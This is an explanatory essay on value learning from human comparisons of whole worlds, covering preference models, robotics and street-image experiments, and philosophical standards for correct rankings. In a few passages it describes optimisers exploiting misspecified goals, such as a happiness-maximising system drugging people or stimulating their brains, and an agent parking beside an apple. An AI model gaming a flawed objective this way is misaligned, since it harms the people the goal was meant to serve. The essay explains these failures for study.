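# Learning human values from comparisons of whole worlds that people cannot fully evaluate

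## What it means to learn values by comparing worlds

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people care about from evidence, so that programmers don't have to write it down themselves. In one version, a system shows a person many pairs of possible worlds and asks which world in each pair is better. It then uses the answers to fit a rule that gives any world a number, including worlds that nobody has judged. A powerful AI system could use that rule to choose among the futures it can bring about.

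Nobody has carried this out with real whole worlds. The evidence comes from theory, small experiments in which people compare things like video clips of simulated robots, the training of language models on people's judgements of their answers, and the psychology of judgement. All of these are some way from the proposal, mostly because a person can watch all of a two-second clip but can't take in a whole world.

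A *world state* is a complete specification of a world at a given time or, in some uses, over its whole history. The *evaluator* is the person who compares the worlds. Because no one can view a complete world state, the evaluator sees a *description* of it, which may be a text, an image or a summary. The *learner* is the system that infers values from the evaluator's answers. A *feature* is any way in which worlds differ that can affect their value, such as how healthy people are. A *value function* is the rule the learner tries to infer, which gives each world a number, higher for better worlds.

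The remaining terms separate what an evaluator answers from what the learner is trying to find out. The *apparent value* of a world is the value it seems to have, given what the evaluator noticed and assumed. The *informed ranking* is the one the evaluator would give if they took into account every feature that matters to them. It is still their own ranking, not someone else's view of what they should like. An *unnoticed feature* is one that matters to the evaluator but did not influence the answer as it should have, because the description omitted it or the evaluator overlooked or misunderstood it.

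### From value learners to human comparisons

The idea of a machine that learns its goal goes back at least to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which defined "value learners" as agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function (the economist's term for a value function), provided that someone tells them what counts as evidence about it. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* later distinguished two forms of the project. A narrow learner picks up everyday aims, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone, while an ambitious learner picks up preferences over very long-term outcomes and could go on pursuing them if its user died tomorrow. *What is ambitious value learning?* defined the ambitious form as learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a system optimising it could do better by people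 than they would do by themselves. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers got small versions to work. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing and robotic agents using only people's choices between pairs of clips. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward function from users' feedback as a general route to systems that do what their users intend. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, described pairwise comparison as a standard tool, which researchers have used for language models and for deciding who should get a donated kidney or how to share out food among food banks.

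The 2017 experiment is the clearest working model of the proposal. The system picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent acting in a simulated environment. A person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or says that they cannot compare them. A neural network fits a reward function to the answers so far, and the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward. The system then takes new clips from the agent's new behaviour. With 700 answers from people, the method performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents that had access to the true reward. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which the researchers had no reward function.

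The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques in the joints. Christiano and colleagues explain in their appendix that they removed this penalty from the reward because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. That is sensible in a simulator, but it would not work for worlds, because people may care a great deal about a feature that nobody can see in a description.

### Why ask about outcomes at all

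Programmers could skip the questions and write the goal down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, shows how this goes wrong with a proposal that Hibbard made in 2001: train a simple recogniser of happy faces, voices and postures, then have an intelligent system act so as to produce as much recognised happiness as possible. The system would get its highest score from huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls. Require real humans, and it drugs them. Forbid drugs, and it stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Each patch closes one path, and the system is still maximising the same count. Soares traces the failure to a general point made by Russell: when a goal depends on only some of the variables that an optimiser controls, the optimiser will often push the others to extremes, including any that people care about. (Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.)

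A second alternative is to copy what people do. But imitation can at best match human performance, as *What is ambitious value learning?* points out, and nobody has ever had to choose a civilisation, so there is no such choice to copy. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the same limitation, that people care about much more than they can demonstrate through action, and argues that a machine would have to infer some of their values from their other values. Asking people about outcomes partly avoids this limitation. In the backflip example, people recognised a good attempt even though they could never have demonstrated the movement with that robot's body.

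Much current work asks people about single decisions instead of whole worlds. Flanigan and Si give a reason to think this loses information about people's values. Suppose someone wants a rule that allocates harms without disproportionately burdening protected groups. Whether the rule should spare a group in one case then depends on whom it spares in all the others, which a question about that one case leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly holistic priorities of this kind cannot be detected from case-by-case answers, even when the learner allows in advance that they may exist. Their result concerns decision rules. Extending it to worlds is an inference, but a natural one, because fairness across a population is a property of the whole pattern, and a whole world contains that pattern. However, a whole world is much more to judge than a single decision.

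Learning values from data does not remove the problems with hand-written goals. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objected that it is just another way of writing down what we want, and should fail in the same ways. This is a strong objection. Soares himself warns that a training set covering every relevant dimension its makers can think of may still miss some. Learning means nobody has to state the trade-offs between features, but it does not guarantee that every feature gets into the data. Ambitious value learning also has a difficulty of its own. According to Arbital, people's answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others, are often inconsistent, and there may be no unified "what I want" behind them.

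### Why ask for comparisons and not scores

In theory, scores seem more informative than comparisons. A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, whereas a choice between two options yields a single bit of information. Anyone who has scores can also turn them into comparisons by ranking them, so scores should contain at least as much information.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people per task. Half of the experiment asked people for numbers, and the other half asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. People who compared directly were wrong 17% of the time for distances between cities and 6% for areas of circles, against 46% and 18% for the converted scores. The gap was small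 for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%, measured as disagreement between people because that task has no right answer), but direct comparison had the lower rate in all seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Comparing was also faster in every task, though this may partly be because the questions came in pairs, which left fewer answers to give.

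Another problem with scores is that people use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements through both pairwise comparisons and individual scores. One annotator gave the top or bottom score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The annotators' rankings matched the group's consensus somewhat better when they compared pairs, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, than when they scored items singly, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement).

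Scores keep some advantages. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons work better only when their noise is low enough to make up for the smaller amount of information they carry. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) found that ratings were easy to collect and gave rough information but did not reliably separate the top items, where comparisons were useful even though they took more effort. This favours comparisons for worlds, since a system that has to pick one world mostly needs to get the top of the list right. In favour of scores, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, points out that "better" need not mean "good", since a poor option can beat a very poor one by a wide margin.

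All this evidence comes from items that people can more or less take in, such as circles. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that even relative judgements can be difficult when the items are harder, since someone who compares two pieces of code without understanding the syntax may judge them by style instead. A comparison is easier to give than a score, but it doesn't help the evaluator understand the items any better.

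### From answers to values

To get from choices to numbers, the learner needs an assumption about how choices depend on values. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference between their values, along an S-shaped logistic curve. Writing V(X) for the value of world X:

P(evaluator chooses X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (V(X) − V(Y))))

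If the two worlds have equal value, the chance is 50%. A lead of 5 points makes it 73%, and a lead of 10 makes it 88%. The 0.2, chosen here for illustration, sets how sharply choices respond to value. Shah and colleagues write the same model with the difference in value divided by a noise parameter, which would be 5 here. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

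The formula depends only on the difference between two worlds' scores. Adding 100 points to every world changes no probability, so the comparisons can show that one world is better than another but not that either is good. The formula also somewhat underestimates evaluators' errors, because it makes the chance of a mistake almost zero when the gap is huge. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used a closely related formula, the Thurstonian model, to fit values to pairwise choices between outcomes, though AI systems rather than people made those choices.

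A human evaluator can respond only to what they noticed, so V stands for the apparent values that drive their answers.

### Three worlds and two rankings

In an invented example, three worlds each have scores from 0 to 10 for people's comfort, health, and control over their institutions. A fully informed evaluator would count control double, so true value is comfort + health + 2 × control. But the actual evaluator does not notice control, perhaps because the descriptions show homes and hospitals but not how people make decisions, so apparent value is comfort + health.

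| World | Comfort | Health | Control | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 27 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 8 | 26 | 10 |

World A, which is comfortable, healthy and run by somebody else, comes last in the informed ranking (B, C, A) but first in the apparent ranking (A, B, C).

Under the formula, an informed evaluator would choose C over A 77% of the time, because C leads by 6 points. An evaluator who doesn't notice control sees A leading by 6 points and chooses A over C 77% of the time, so the mistaken preference looks just as strong to a learner as the informed one would. B beats C either way, 55% of the time when the evaluator is informed and 65% when not. This is the only one of the three pairs that stays in the right order, and even here the preference looks stronger than it should. A system that trusted the apparent ranking would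 pick A, which is 7 points worse than B, even if the evaluator had been careful and honest.

### The steps of the task

1. Choose which worlds to compare and what each description will contain. In the example, whoever writes the descriptions decides whether a word about institutions appears in them.
2. Decide what would make a ranking correct. The example stipulates a formula for true value. For real worlds, someone has to say whose informed judgement counts, and how informed it must be.
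3. Ask evaluators to compare pairs, and settle what they may answer when two worlds seem equal or impossible to compare.
4. Fit a value function to the answers. A hundred worlds already make 4,950 pairs, so most rankings will rest on comparisons that nobody made.
5. Look for features that the evaluators missed.
6. Correct the fitted values for those features and, where possible, help evaluators to judge more of each world directly.
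7. Choose a world, using a ranking that is probably still wrong somewhere.

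## Choosing the worlds and how to describe them

Before evaluators can compare two worlds, a designer has to decide what counts as a world, what vocabulary to describe it in, how long the description should be, and whether to present it as text, images or video. Each choice limits what the designer can learn from the comparisons, even if the evaluators are careful.

### A snapshot or a whole history

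The easiest thing to show is a snapshot, meaning the world at one moment. But people care about how the moments in a history relate to each other. A designer would miss this by having people rank snapshots, fitting a score to each one, and valuing a history by adding up the scores of its moments.

Scoring each year separately and adding up the scores cannot capture a preference for variety. Suppose a town can have quiet years (Q) and festive years (F), and over four years someone prefers QFQF to both QQQQ and FFFF. If a quiet year scores 10 and a festive one 9, the totals are 40 for QQQQ, 38 for QFQF and 36 for FFFF. Whatever the two scores are, the mixture's total is halfway between the other two, so it can never be the highest.

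Adding up scores over time also hides whether a world is getting better or worse. A world whose health score goes 3, 5, 7 over three decades has the same total as one that goes 7, 5, 3, though most people would rather live in the first. The designer could give later decades more weight, but couldn't learn from a ranking of snapshots whether to do so or how much weight to add.

Promises are harder still. Two towns might look identical today, each with a car park by the river, even though the council in one had promised to keep the riverbank as a meadow. A complete snapshot would usually contain some trace of the promise, such as the minutes of a meeting, so a score could in principle depend on it. But a broken promise that everyone had forgotten and nobody had written down would count the same as no promise.

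*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how scoring single moments can miss an event that matters. To train an agent to eat apples in a simulated arena, contractors watched clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, which depended mostly on the distance to the nearest apple. A network then learned to predict the height of the curve from single frames. An agent that maximised this prediction would walk up to an apple and stay there, because eating is a change between frames. So the researchers added a bonus by hand, worth 100 points whenever the predicted score reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. This fix works when the designer knows which event is missing, but using it for whole worlds would mean going back to hand-written goals.

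Even a long stretch of a world's history may not be enough to determine how good that world is. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) describes a task in which you get 10 points for pressing a button on any day and lose 10 if you never press it. After a million days without a press, either score is still possible.

Histories are therefore the better choice, but they give the evaluator even more to judge. One way to limit this is to start every history today, since the system is choosing among futures that all share the same past. A description could then consist of a few dated snapshots and the main events that connect them.

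### Physical states or human concepts

In principle, a designer could describe a world by listing the position of every particle. This would leave nothing out, but nobody could tell from the list whether anyone in that world was happy.

Another option is to describe only what the evaluator would personally experience in each world, since people are well placed to judge that. A commenter on de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) gives an example of what this misses. Your best friend is dying, and you have two pills. With the first, he recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. With the second, he dies, but you will believe he is well and will hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter presumes that you would choose the first, although the second gives you better experiences. De Blanc's general point is that people must evaluate futures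 inside their own minds, but they can evaluate any property of a future they predict, such as how many people are alive in it.

The remaining option is to describe worlds in ordinary human concepts such as friends, trees and promises. People can judge worlds described this way, but the learner may not know what the words refer to. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay by independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about this difficulty. It opens with an AI that shows someone snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking.

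Wentworth's argument starts from the fact that people mostly value things they never observe directly. For example, you see a smile and infer that someone is happy. Their happiness is a *latent variable*, a quantity in your model of the world but not in your sense data. You want them to be happy, not just to look happy to you. So the inputs to your values are variables in your own model, which you take to stand for real things. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in some other model of it.

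People sometimes value things that don't exist. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants real ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what a helpful system should do for this person if there are no ghosts. Wentworth presents this as a dilemma. If the system adopts the human's model of the world, it will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but if it uses its own better model, the things the human cares about may not appear in it. Asking people to rank the system's possible actions doesn't help much, because people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit their model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's.

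Suppose an evaluator prefers a world with "strong communities". The learner has to infer which of its own variables this answer is about. It might pick out how often neighbours meet, when the evaluator meant whether they would help each other in a crisis. The learner would then learn the wrong thing even though the description was clear and the evaluator answered honestly.

The best reply to the pointers problem comes partly from Wentworth himself. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about others. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice this too, because the pattern helps anyone make predictions. Wentworth turned this idea into a research plan, which he explains in the AI safety podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022). The *natural abstraction hypothesis*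 is roughly that many different kinds of learner would arrive at the same high-level concepts. If this is true of most things people value, a designer can describe worlds in ordinary language and expect the learner to have matching variables.

Trees are an easy case, though. A system that predicts people would probably also need a concept of promising, since promises change what people do. It is less clear that the system would need a concept of a dignified life, which people may care about just as much.

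Demski instead objects to the idea that values attach to complete physical worlds. In the view he criticizes, which he calls *reductive utility*, a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent's preferences assign every such world a number, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. The last requirement excludes the button task, because a program looking for the first press would search forever in a world where nobody ever presses the button. The view also requires a complicated utility function. If the universe consists of quarks and people value beauty, the function has to identify beauty from the configuration of quarks.

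Demski prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which values attach to *events*. An event is anything that an agent can think of as being the case, such as "the river is clean". A world is then just an event that settles every question, and there may be no such events, since it may always be possible to add another detail. The main requirement is that the value of an event is an average over the ways it could come true. If A and B are the two ways that E could happen, then

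V(E) = P(A given E) × V(A) + P(B given E) × V(B)

Suppose a clean river has a 75% chance of containing fish, and you value a clean river with fish at 20 and one without at 12. A clean river is then worth 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 12 = 18. You can work this out without assigning a value to any complete world.

A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that physical worlds are an awkward basis for values but thought the alternative only hinted at a solution, because it still needs to specify what language the events are described in and how the events' values should change as the agent learns more. The reviewer also pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which deals with the same difficulty while keeping a utility function, although it replaces ordinary averages with a different kind. These are good objections to Demski's proposal as a complete theory of rational preference. Someone designing comparisons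 doesn't need a complete theory, because evaluators only ever see descriptions, and a description is an event.

### What a short description stands for

A readable description is about a page long whether the world contains one village or a thousand planets. Suppose that worlds differ in 1,000 yes-or-no respects and that a page can specify 100 of them. Each description then fits 2^900 different worlds, a number with 271 digits. A two-page description would still fit 2^800 worlds, a number with 241 digits. Evaluators therefore compare two sets of worlds, each containing every world that fits its description. Deriving a ranking of complete worlds from these comparisons is a separate step.

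An evaluator can judge a set of worlds in at least three ways: by imagining a typical member, averaging over the members, or considering the worst one. These methods can lead to different choices. In the invented example below, each description fits ten equally likely worlds.

| Description | Values of the ten worlds | Typical | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | eight worth 30, two worth 5 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
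| Y | nine worth 28, one worth 12 | 28 | 26.4 | 12 |
| Z | all worth 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Three people with exactly the same values could make three different choices if one imagines a typical world, one averages, and one looks at the worst case.

Without instructions, most people would probably imagine a typical case, but this ignores unlikely disasters. Averaging over the possibilities takes them into account, and Demski's framework requires it, but the result depends on how likely the evaluator thinks each possibility is. For example, two people who care equally about freedom may disagree about a description of a rich society because only one of them assumes that rich societies are usually free.

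Averaging also assumes that the resulting world is a random draw from the set, but a system that searches for worlds does not draw at random. It might pick whichever member of X is easiest to bring about, and that could be one of the two worth 5. Judging by the worst case protects against this, but nearly every short description fits some terrible world. "Everyone is healthy and well housed" doesn't rule out secret prisons, for example, so almost all descriptions would get the same very low score.

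None of the three is good enough to be an unstated default. The designer should tell evaluators which one to use and what to assume about everything the description leaves out, for example that it stays as it is today. The world the system chooses then has to satisfy that assumption, or the evaluators' answers won't apply to it.

Researchers can also check the answers quickly by asking an evaluator to rank "a prosperous country", "a prosperous country with free elections" and "a prosperous country without free elections". Under all three ways of judging, the first can't be better than both of the others, because every prosperous country is one or the other. If the evaluator ranks it highest, they probably pictured something different each time.

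### Text, images or simulations

In a text, a writer can mention laws, motives, secrets and events centuries apart, but evaluators will know only what the writer thought to include. Images contain many details that nobody had to think of, and people take them in quickly, but a photograph of a street doesn't show who governs it.

The largest relevant experiment with images is *Deep Learning the City* (Dubey, Naik and colleagues, 2016), which used 110,988 Google Street View images from 56 cities. Between 2013 and 2016, 81,630 online volunteers saw random pairs of these images and answered one of six questions, such as "Which place looks safer?" or "Which place looks more depressing?". They gave 1,169,078 answers, or only 3.35 comparisons per image per question, while a standard ranking method would have needed 24 to 36. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict the winner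 directly from the two images, so that it could apply what it learned from one street to another.

The best network correctly predicted the volunteers' choice on pairs not used in training 73.5% of the time for safety and 62.8% for how depressing a place looked, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures exclude the 13.2% of comparisons in which people judged the two places equal. The choice of images mattered as well as the number of answers. With the same number of comparisons, training on images from 56 cities instead of four improved accuracy for all three network designs the team tried, by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. That gives some reason to show evaluators a wide variety of worlds.

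This is the closest anyone has come to learning from comparisons of places at scale, and it shows that a network can extend people's judgements to places they never judged. But the volunteers said only which place *looked* safer, so their answers reflect apparent value. The network rated highways with forest cover as highly safe, although the data contained nothing about their accident records.

*Cross-View Urban Sensing* (2026) moves further from direct human judgment by predicting five kinds of street-level impression for whole road networks in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Manila. It learns from a sample of street images, then predicts impressions from satellite-derived data and information about the surroundings. The study combines the resulting maps with population data to measure which groups live in places that look worse. It therefore uses people's impressions to describe how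 whole cities differ, although nobody has compared the cities as wholes.

Designers can use simulation to show people histories, including ones that have never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. The system first learns a generative model of its environment, which can produce realistic sequences of events, or trajectories. It then generates trajectories to show a user, who labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of networks learns to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats. The users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward, so the results are about how to choose questions and not about how people answer them.

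ReQueST looks for four kinds of trajectory: ones the networks disagree about, ones they predict to be very good, ones they predict to be very bad, and ones unlike anything labelled so far. The second kind is especially useful for worlds, because it brings up false favourites before the system acts on them. Each search looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory serves the purpose of the search, p is its probability under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ at zero, the system can ask about things that could never happen.

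In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner far from the trap and was tested from the corner next to it. Methods limited to queries about real trajectories never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST used queries about places the agent had never been, recognised every unsafe state and never entered one. The researchers had designed the task so that queries about impossible jumps would help. In a car-racing game, however, ReQueST did best when its queries were limited to feasible trajectories, partly because unrealistic ones can be hard for users to interpret. This is a difficulty for comparisons of worlds, because the strangest worlds may teach the learner most but will also be the hardest for people to understand.

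Rahtz and colleagues used ReQueST with real people in their apple experiment. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so the system could learn to simulate it, while drawing the curves took only 10 hours. In the version where the agent could fall off the edge, it ate two of the three apples on average and had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents than a standard learning agent. The standard agent ate all three but fell off more than 900 times while learning. Most of the human effort went into making the clips accurate enough to judge, and the same would surely be true of simulated societies.

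Simulations can also be wrong in ways that make a world look better. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two simulated paths through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three because it goes through a wall. Someone asked which path is better at the task may choose the shorter one, and the learner will then value something impossible. *RENEW* instead asks which path is more realistic and uses the answers to correct the simulator. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each path's value with the logarithm of its probability under the simulator.

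Learning a simulator from scratch this way took about a million answers from a program to match learning from 1,000 observed transitions. Repairing an existing simulator took far fewer answers. Its accuracy on 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2% with 1,600 answers, aimed at the places where it was least certain. Bhamidipaty and colleagues only aim to catch errors that people spot immediately, such as objects passing through walls. An economy that could never work may look normal in a simulation, so evaluators would need experts or other evidence to rule it out.

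Much of the recent work on comparing simulated worlds is about this kind of realism. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how engineers use video generators as *world models*, which produce possible futures for a robot to learn from. Engineers also train reward models to judge the videos. *WorldReward* (2026) generates pairs of videos from the same starting image, caption and camera path, with about 100,000 training examples and a separate test set of 760 pairs. *WorldPhy* (2026) checks its reward model against people, who choose between two videos made under the same conditions or state no preference, with 50 pairs from world models that the reward model had not trained on. Matching pairs like this would also help when comparing whole worlds, because it makes it easier to see what a preference is about. But the people in these tests are judging videos, and someone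 can prefer a video because it is more convincing, even if they would hate to live in the world it shows.

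## Deciding what would make a ranking correct

Outside the three-world example, no formula gives the true value of a world. If someone picks a comfortable world with an unelected government over a freer one, a designer who calls this a mistake has to say what the right answer would have been for that person.

The correct ranking might be the one the evaluator would give with full information, or the one they would give after deliberating carefully. There might be no ranking until somebody asks for one. Or the evaluator's values might not fit into a single ranking.

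### What the evaluator would want with full information

The philosopher Peter Railton gave a well-known version of the full-information standard. He imagines an ordinary person, A, and an improved version of that person, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows all the facts, including facts about themselves. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants. For example, A+ already knows how every detective novel ends and may not want to read one, but could still want A to enjoy them.

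This standard allows for mistakes without imposing anyone else's values. But in *Facts and values*, Railton (2003) sets moral value aside and considers only what is good for a person or group. People who compare worlds also care about strangers. A designer would therefore have to ask A+ which world A should choose, given everything A cares about, which is close to the informed ranking.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, reconstructs his argument. To compare the lives A could lead, the fully informed A+ has to know what each is like. Some experiences teach things that nobody can learn in any other way, so A+ would have to live the lives. If A+ lives them one after another and remembers them all, the later lives will differ from the ones A would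 have led, since someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience growing up in a village and believing there is nowhere else. If A+ instead forgets each life before starting the next, A+ judges from many separate standpoints, and it is unclear which judgement should count when they conflict.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that the accounts she criticises require A+ to comprehend every life imaginatively as well as intellectually. Rosati doubts that this makes sense for one person, because appreciating a life from the inside takes a particular character, and the characters that suit different lives can be incompatible. She also argues that A might have no reason to listen to A+, whose concerns could have become quite different from A's. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that A's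 ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of A's motivation, so A+ can take them into account.

Gwern collects several replies to Sobel. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is roughly right, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that A+ could judge a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view. Gwern himself replies that Sobel needs a judge who never errs, which no ethical system can supply. A commenter adds that we can rank a day spent reading a good book against a day spent being beaten up by baboons without living either. These replies show that many comparisons are possible, but not that a perfect judge could settle every close case.

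David Enoch asks why anyone should idealise people's desires. We charge a watch's batteries so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, charging it would be pointless. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why their informed desires should do this better than their actual ones.

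This is a problem for a theory of what value is, but less of one for comparing worlds, because many of the mistakes are about facts. Whether World A holds elections doesn't depend on what the evaluator thinks, so an evaluator who chose A on the false assumption that it does made a factual mistake.

A designer can therefore use a more modest standard, under which the correct ranking is the one the evaluator would give if they understood the facts about these two worlds that matter to them. This doesn't require living every life, but it leaves open how much information is enough. Loeb (1995) objects that if the information includes only the scientific knowledge of a person's own time, what is good for them implausibly depends on when they live. This dependence is tolerable if the learner's ranking stays open to revision and the system hasn't already done something irreversible.

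The modest standard also keeps the evaluator's point of view, which may differ from that of the world's inhabitants. According to Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, not on how you would have felt if you had never led it. An evaluator might dislike a world of monasteries whose inhabitants love it. If the evaluator cares how the inhabitants feel about their world, the description should include this.

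### What the evaluator says after deliberating

Full information is only one way to idealise a person. *On the limits of idealized values* also lists reflection, argument, and negotiation between representatives of different perspectives. These are more practical because a designer can give an evaluator a week to reflect, some opposing arguments and a chance to ask questions, whereas nobody can consult A+.

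But the result may depend on how the discussion goes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some reversed their earlier judgement when the researchers argued for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

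If two equally careful discussions could lead the same person to opposite rankings, deliberation alone doesn't show which ranking is right. Since nobody can deliberate twice from scratch, a designer can test for this by giving similar groups the same facts but different advocates and a different order of arguments. If every group prefers the same world, the answer probably doesn't depend on how the discussion went. If the groups split, the designer should record that the question has no stable answer yet. Setting these questions aside leaves fewer usable comparisons, but the remaining ones are more trustworthy.

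### Answers that the question helps to create

Both of these standards suggest that the evaluator already has a ranking. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found evidence that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, and that the way of asking affects the result. In their best-known experiments, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. So using comparisons instead of scores may change the ranking as well as the amount of noise in it.

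Irrelevant numbers can also change how much people would pay for goods. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the numbers were the last digits of people's social security numbers.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) build on this research in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that applies, such as freedom or comfort. The person then works out, where they can, how to trade those values off in this context, and finally decides.

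A person's ranking can be mistaken even if they formed it only when asked, because the values behind it may be older. Someone who has never compared A with B may have cared about fair elections all their life. An answer that ignored elections would leave out something they already valued, and an answer influenced by their social security number would depend on something that was never a reason to prefer either world.

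The trade-offs are less certain. Someone may never have considered how much comfort would make up for giving up elections. If a learner concludes that the person values control exactly twice as much as comfort, that ratio may come partly from the questions asked.

### Values that do not fit one ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term *preferential gap* for cases where someone prefers neither of two options but also doesn't regard them as equal. In their example, someone may have such a gap when choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. These gaps can arise when values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them all.

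A small improvement shows how a gap differs from a tie. Suppose the democracy (D) also offers a free bus pass, and call this improved option D+. If D and the secure country (S) were exactly equal, the bus pass would make D+ better than S. But the person may still be unable to choose. No value function can represent this, because

V(D) = V(S) and V(D+) > V(D) together imply V(D+) > V(S)

Setting V(D) a little above or below V(S) doesn't help, since that would turn the gap into a preference. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that the options may still be comparable, because they can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

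A learner can represent the gap by keeping separate scores. For example, D might score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, D+ 9 and 3, and S 1 and 9. If one option beats another only when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, D+ beats D, but S neither beats nor loses to either of them. A drawback of this rule is that many pairs of worlds stay unranked.

A defender of single rankings can reply that people make such trade-offs all the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this is reasonable for narrow choices such as buying groceries, where a single score can work. But a choice between whole worlds is about as broad as a choice can be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences. Evaluators at least need a way to report that they cannot decide.

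Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to treating preferences as the basis of human values. A preference ranks two options without giving the reason. Suppose two people choose world B over world A, one because B's citizens can vote and the other because B has kept its old traditions. They may still disagree about a third world that has elections but no traditions. A learner therefore needs the reasons as well to predict judgements about new worlds.

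People's answers can also address different questions. In one example, most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. That may be good evidence about what users would enjoy, but not about what is best once copyright holders' claims are considered. Likewise, "Which world is better?" could mean better for the evaluator, better for the inhabitants, or better overall, so the designer has to specify which.

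Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would agree on, rather than with preferences. A good assistant, for instance, would not pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better. This is a reasonable way to decide what a system may do with a ranking. But people can also overlook things when they agree on standards, so their judgements would still need correcting.

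### Why choices cannot separate values from mistakes

Even after a designer settles on one of these standards, the learner has to work out which of the evaluator's choices reflect their values and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a pair. The *reward function* R represents what the person wants, and the *planner* p turns what they want into behaviour, including all their biases and mistakes. A *policy* π lists what the person does in every possible situation. A pair fits the person if

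p(R) = π

The learner sees only π. For any reward function whatsoever, some planner produces the observed policy, so behaviour by itself rules out no values at all. Four pairs that fit the same person show how different the explanations can be:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| R, a sensible account of their values | Fairly well, with some human biases |
| The exact opposite of R | By getting everything backwards |
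| Nothing | By following a fixed list of actions |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |

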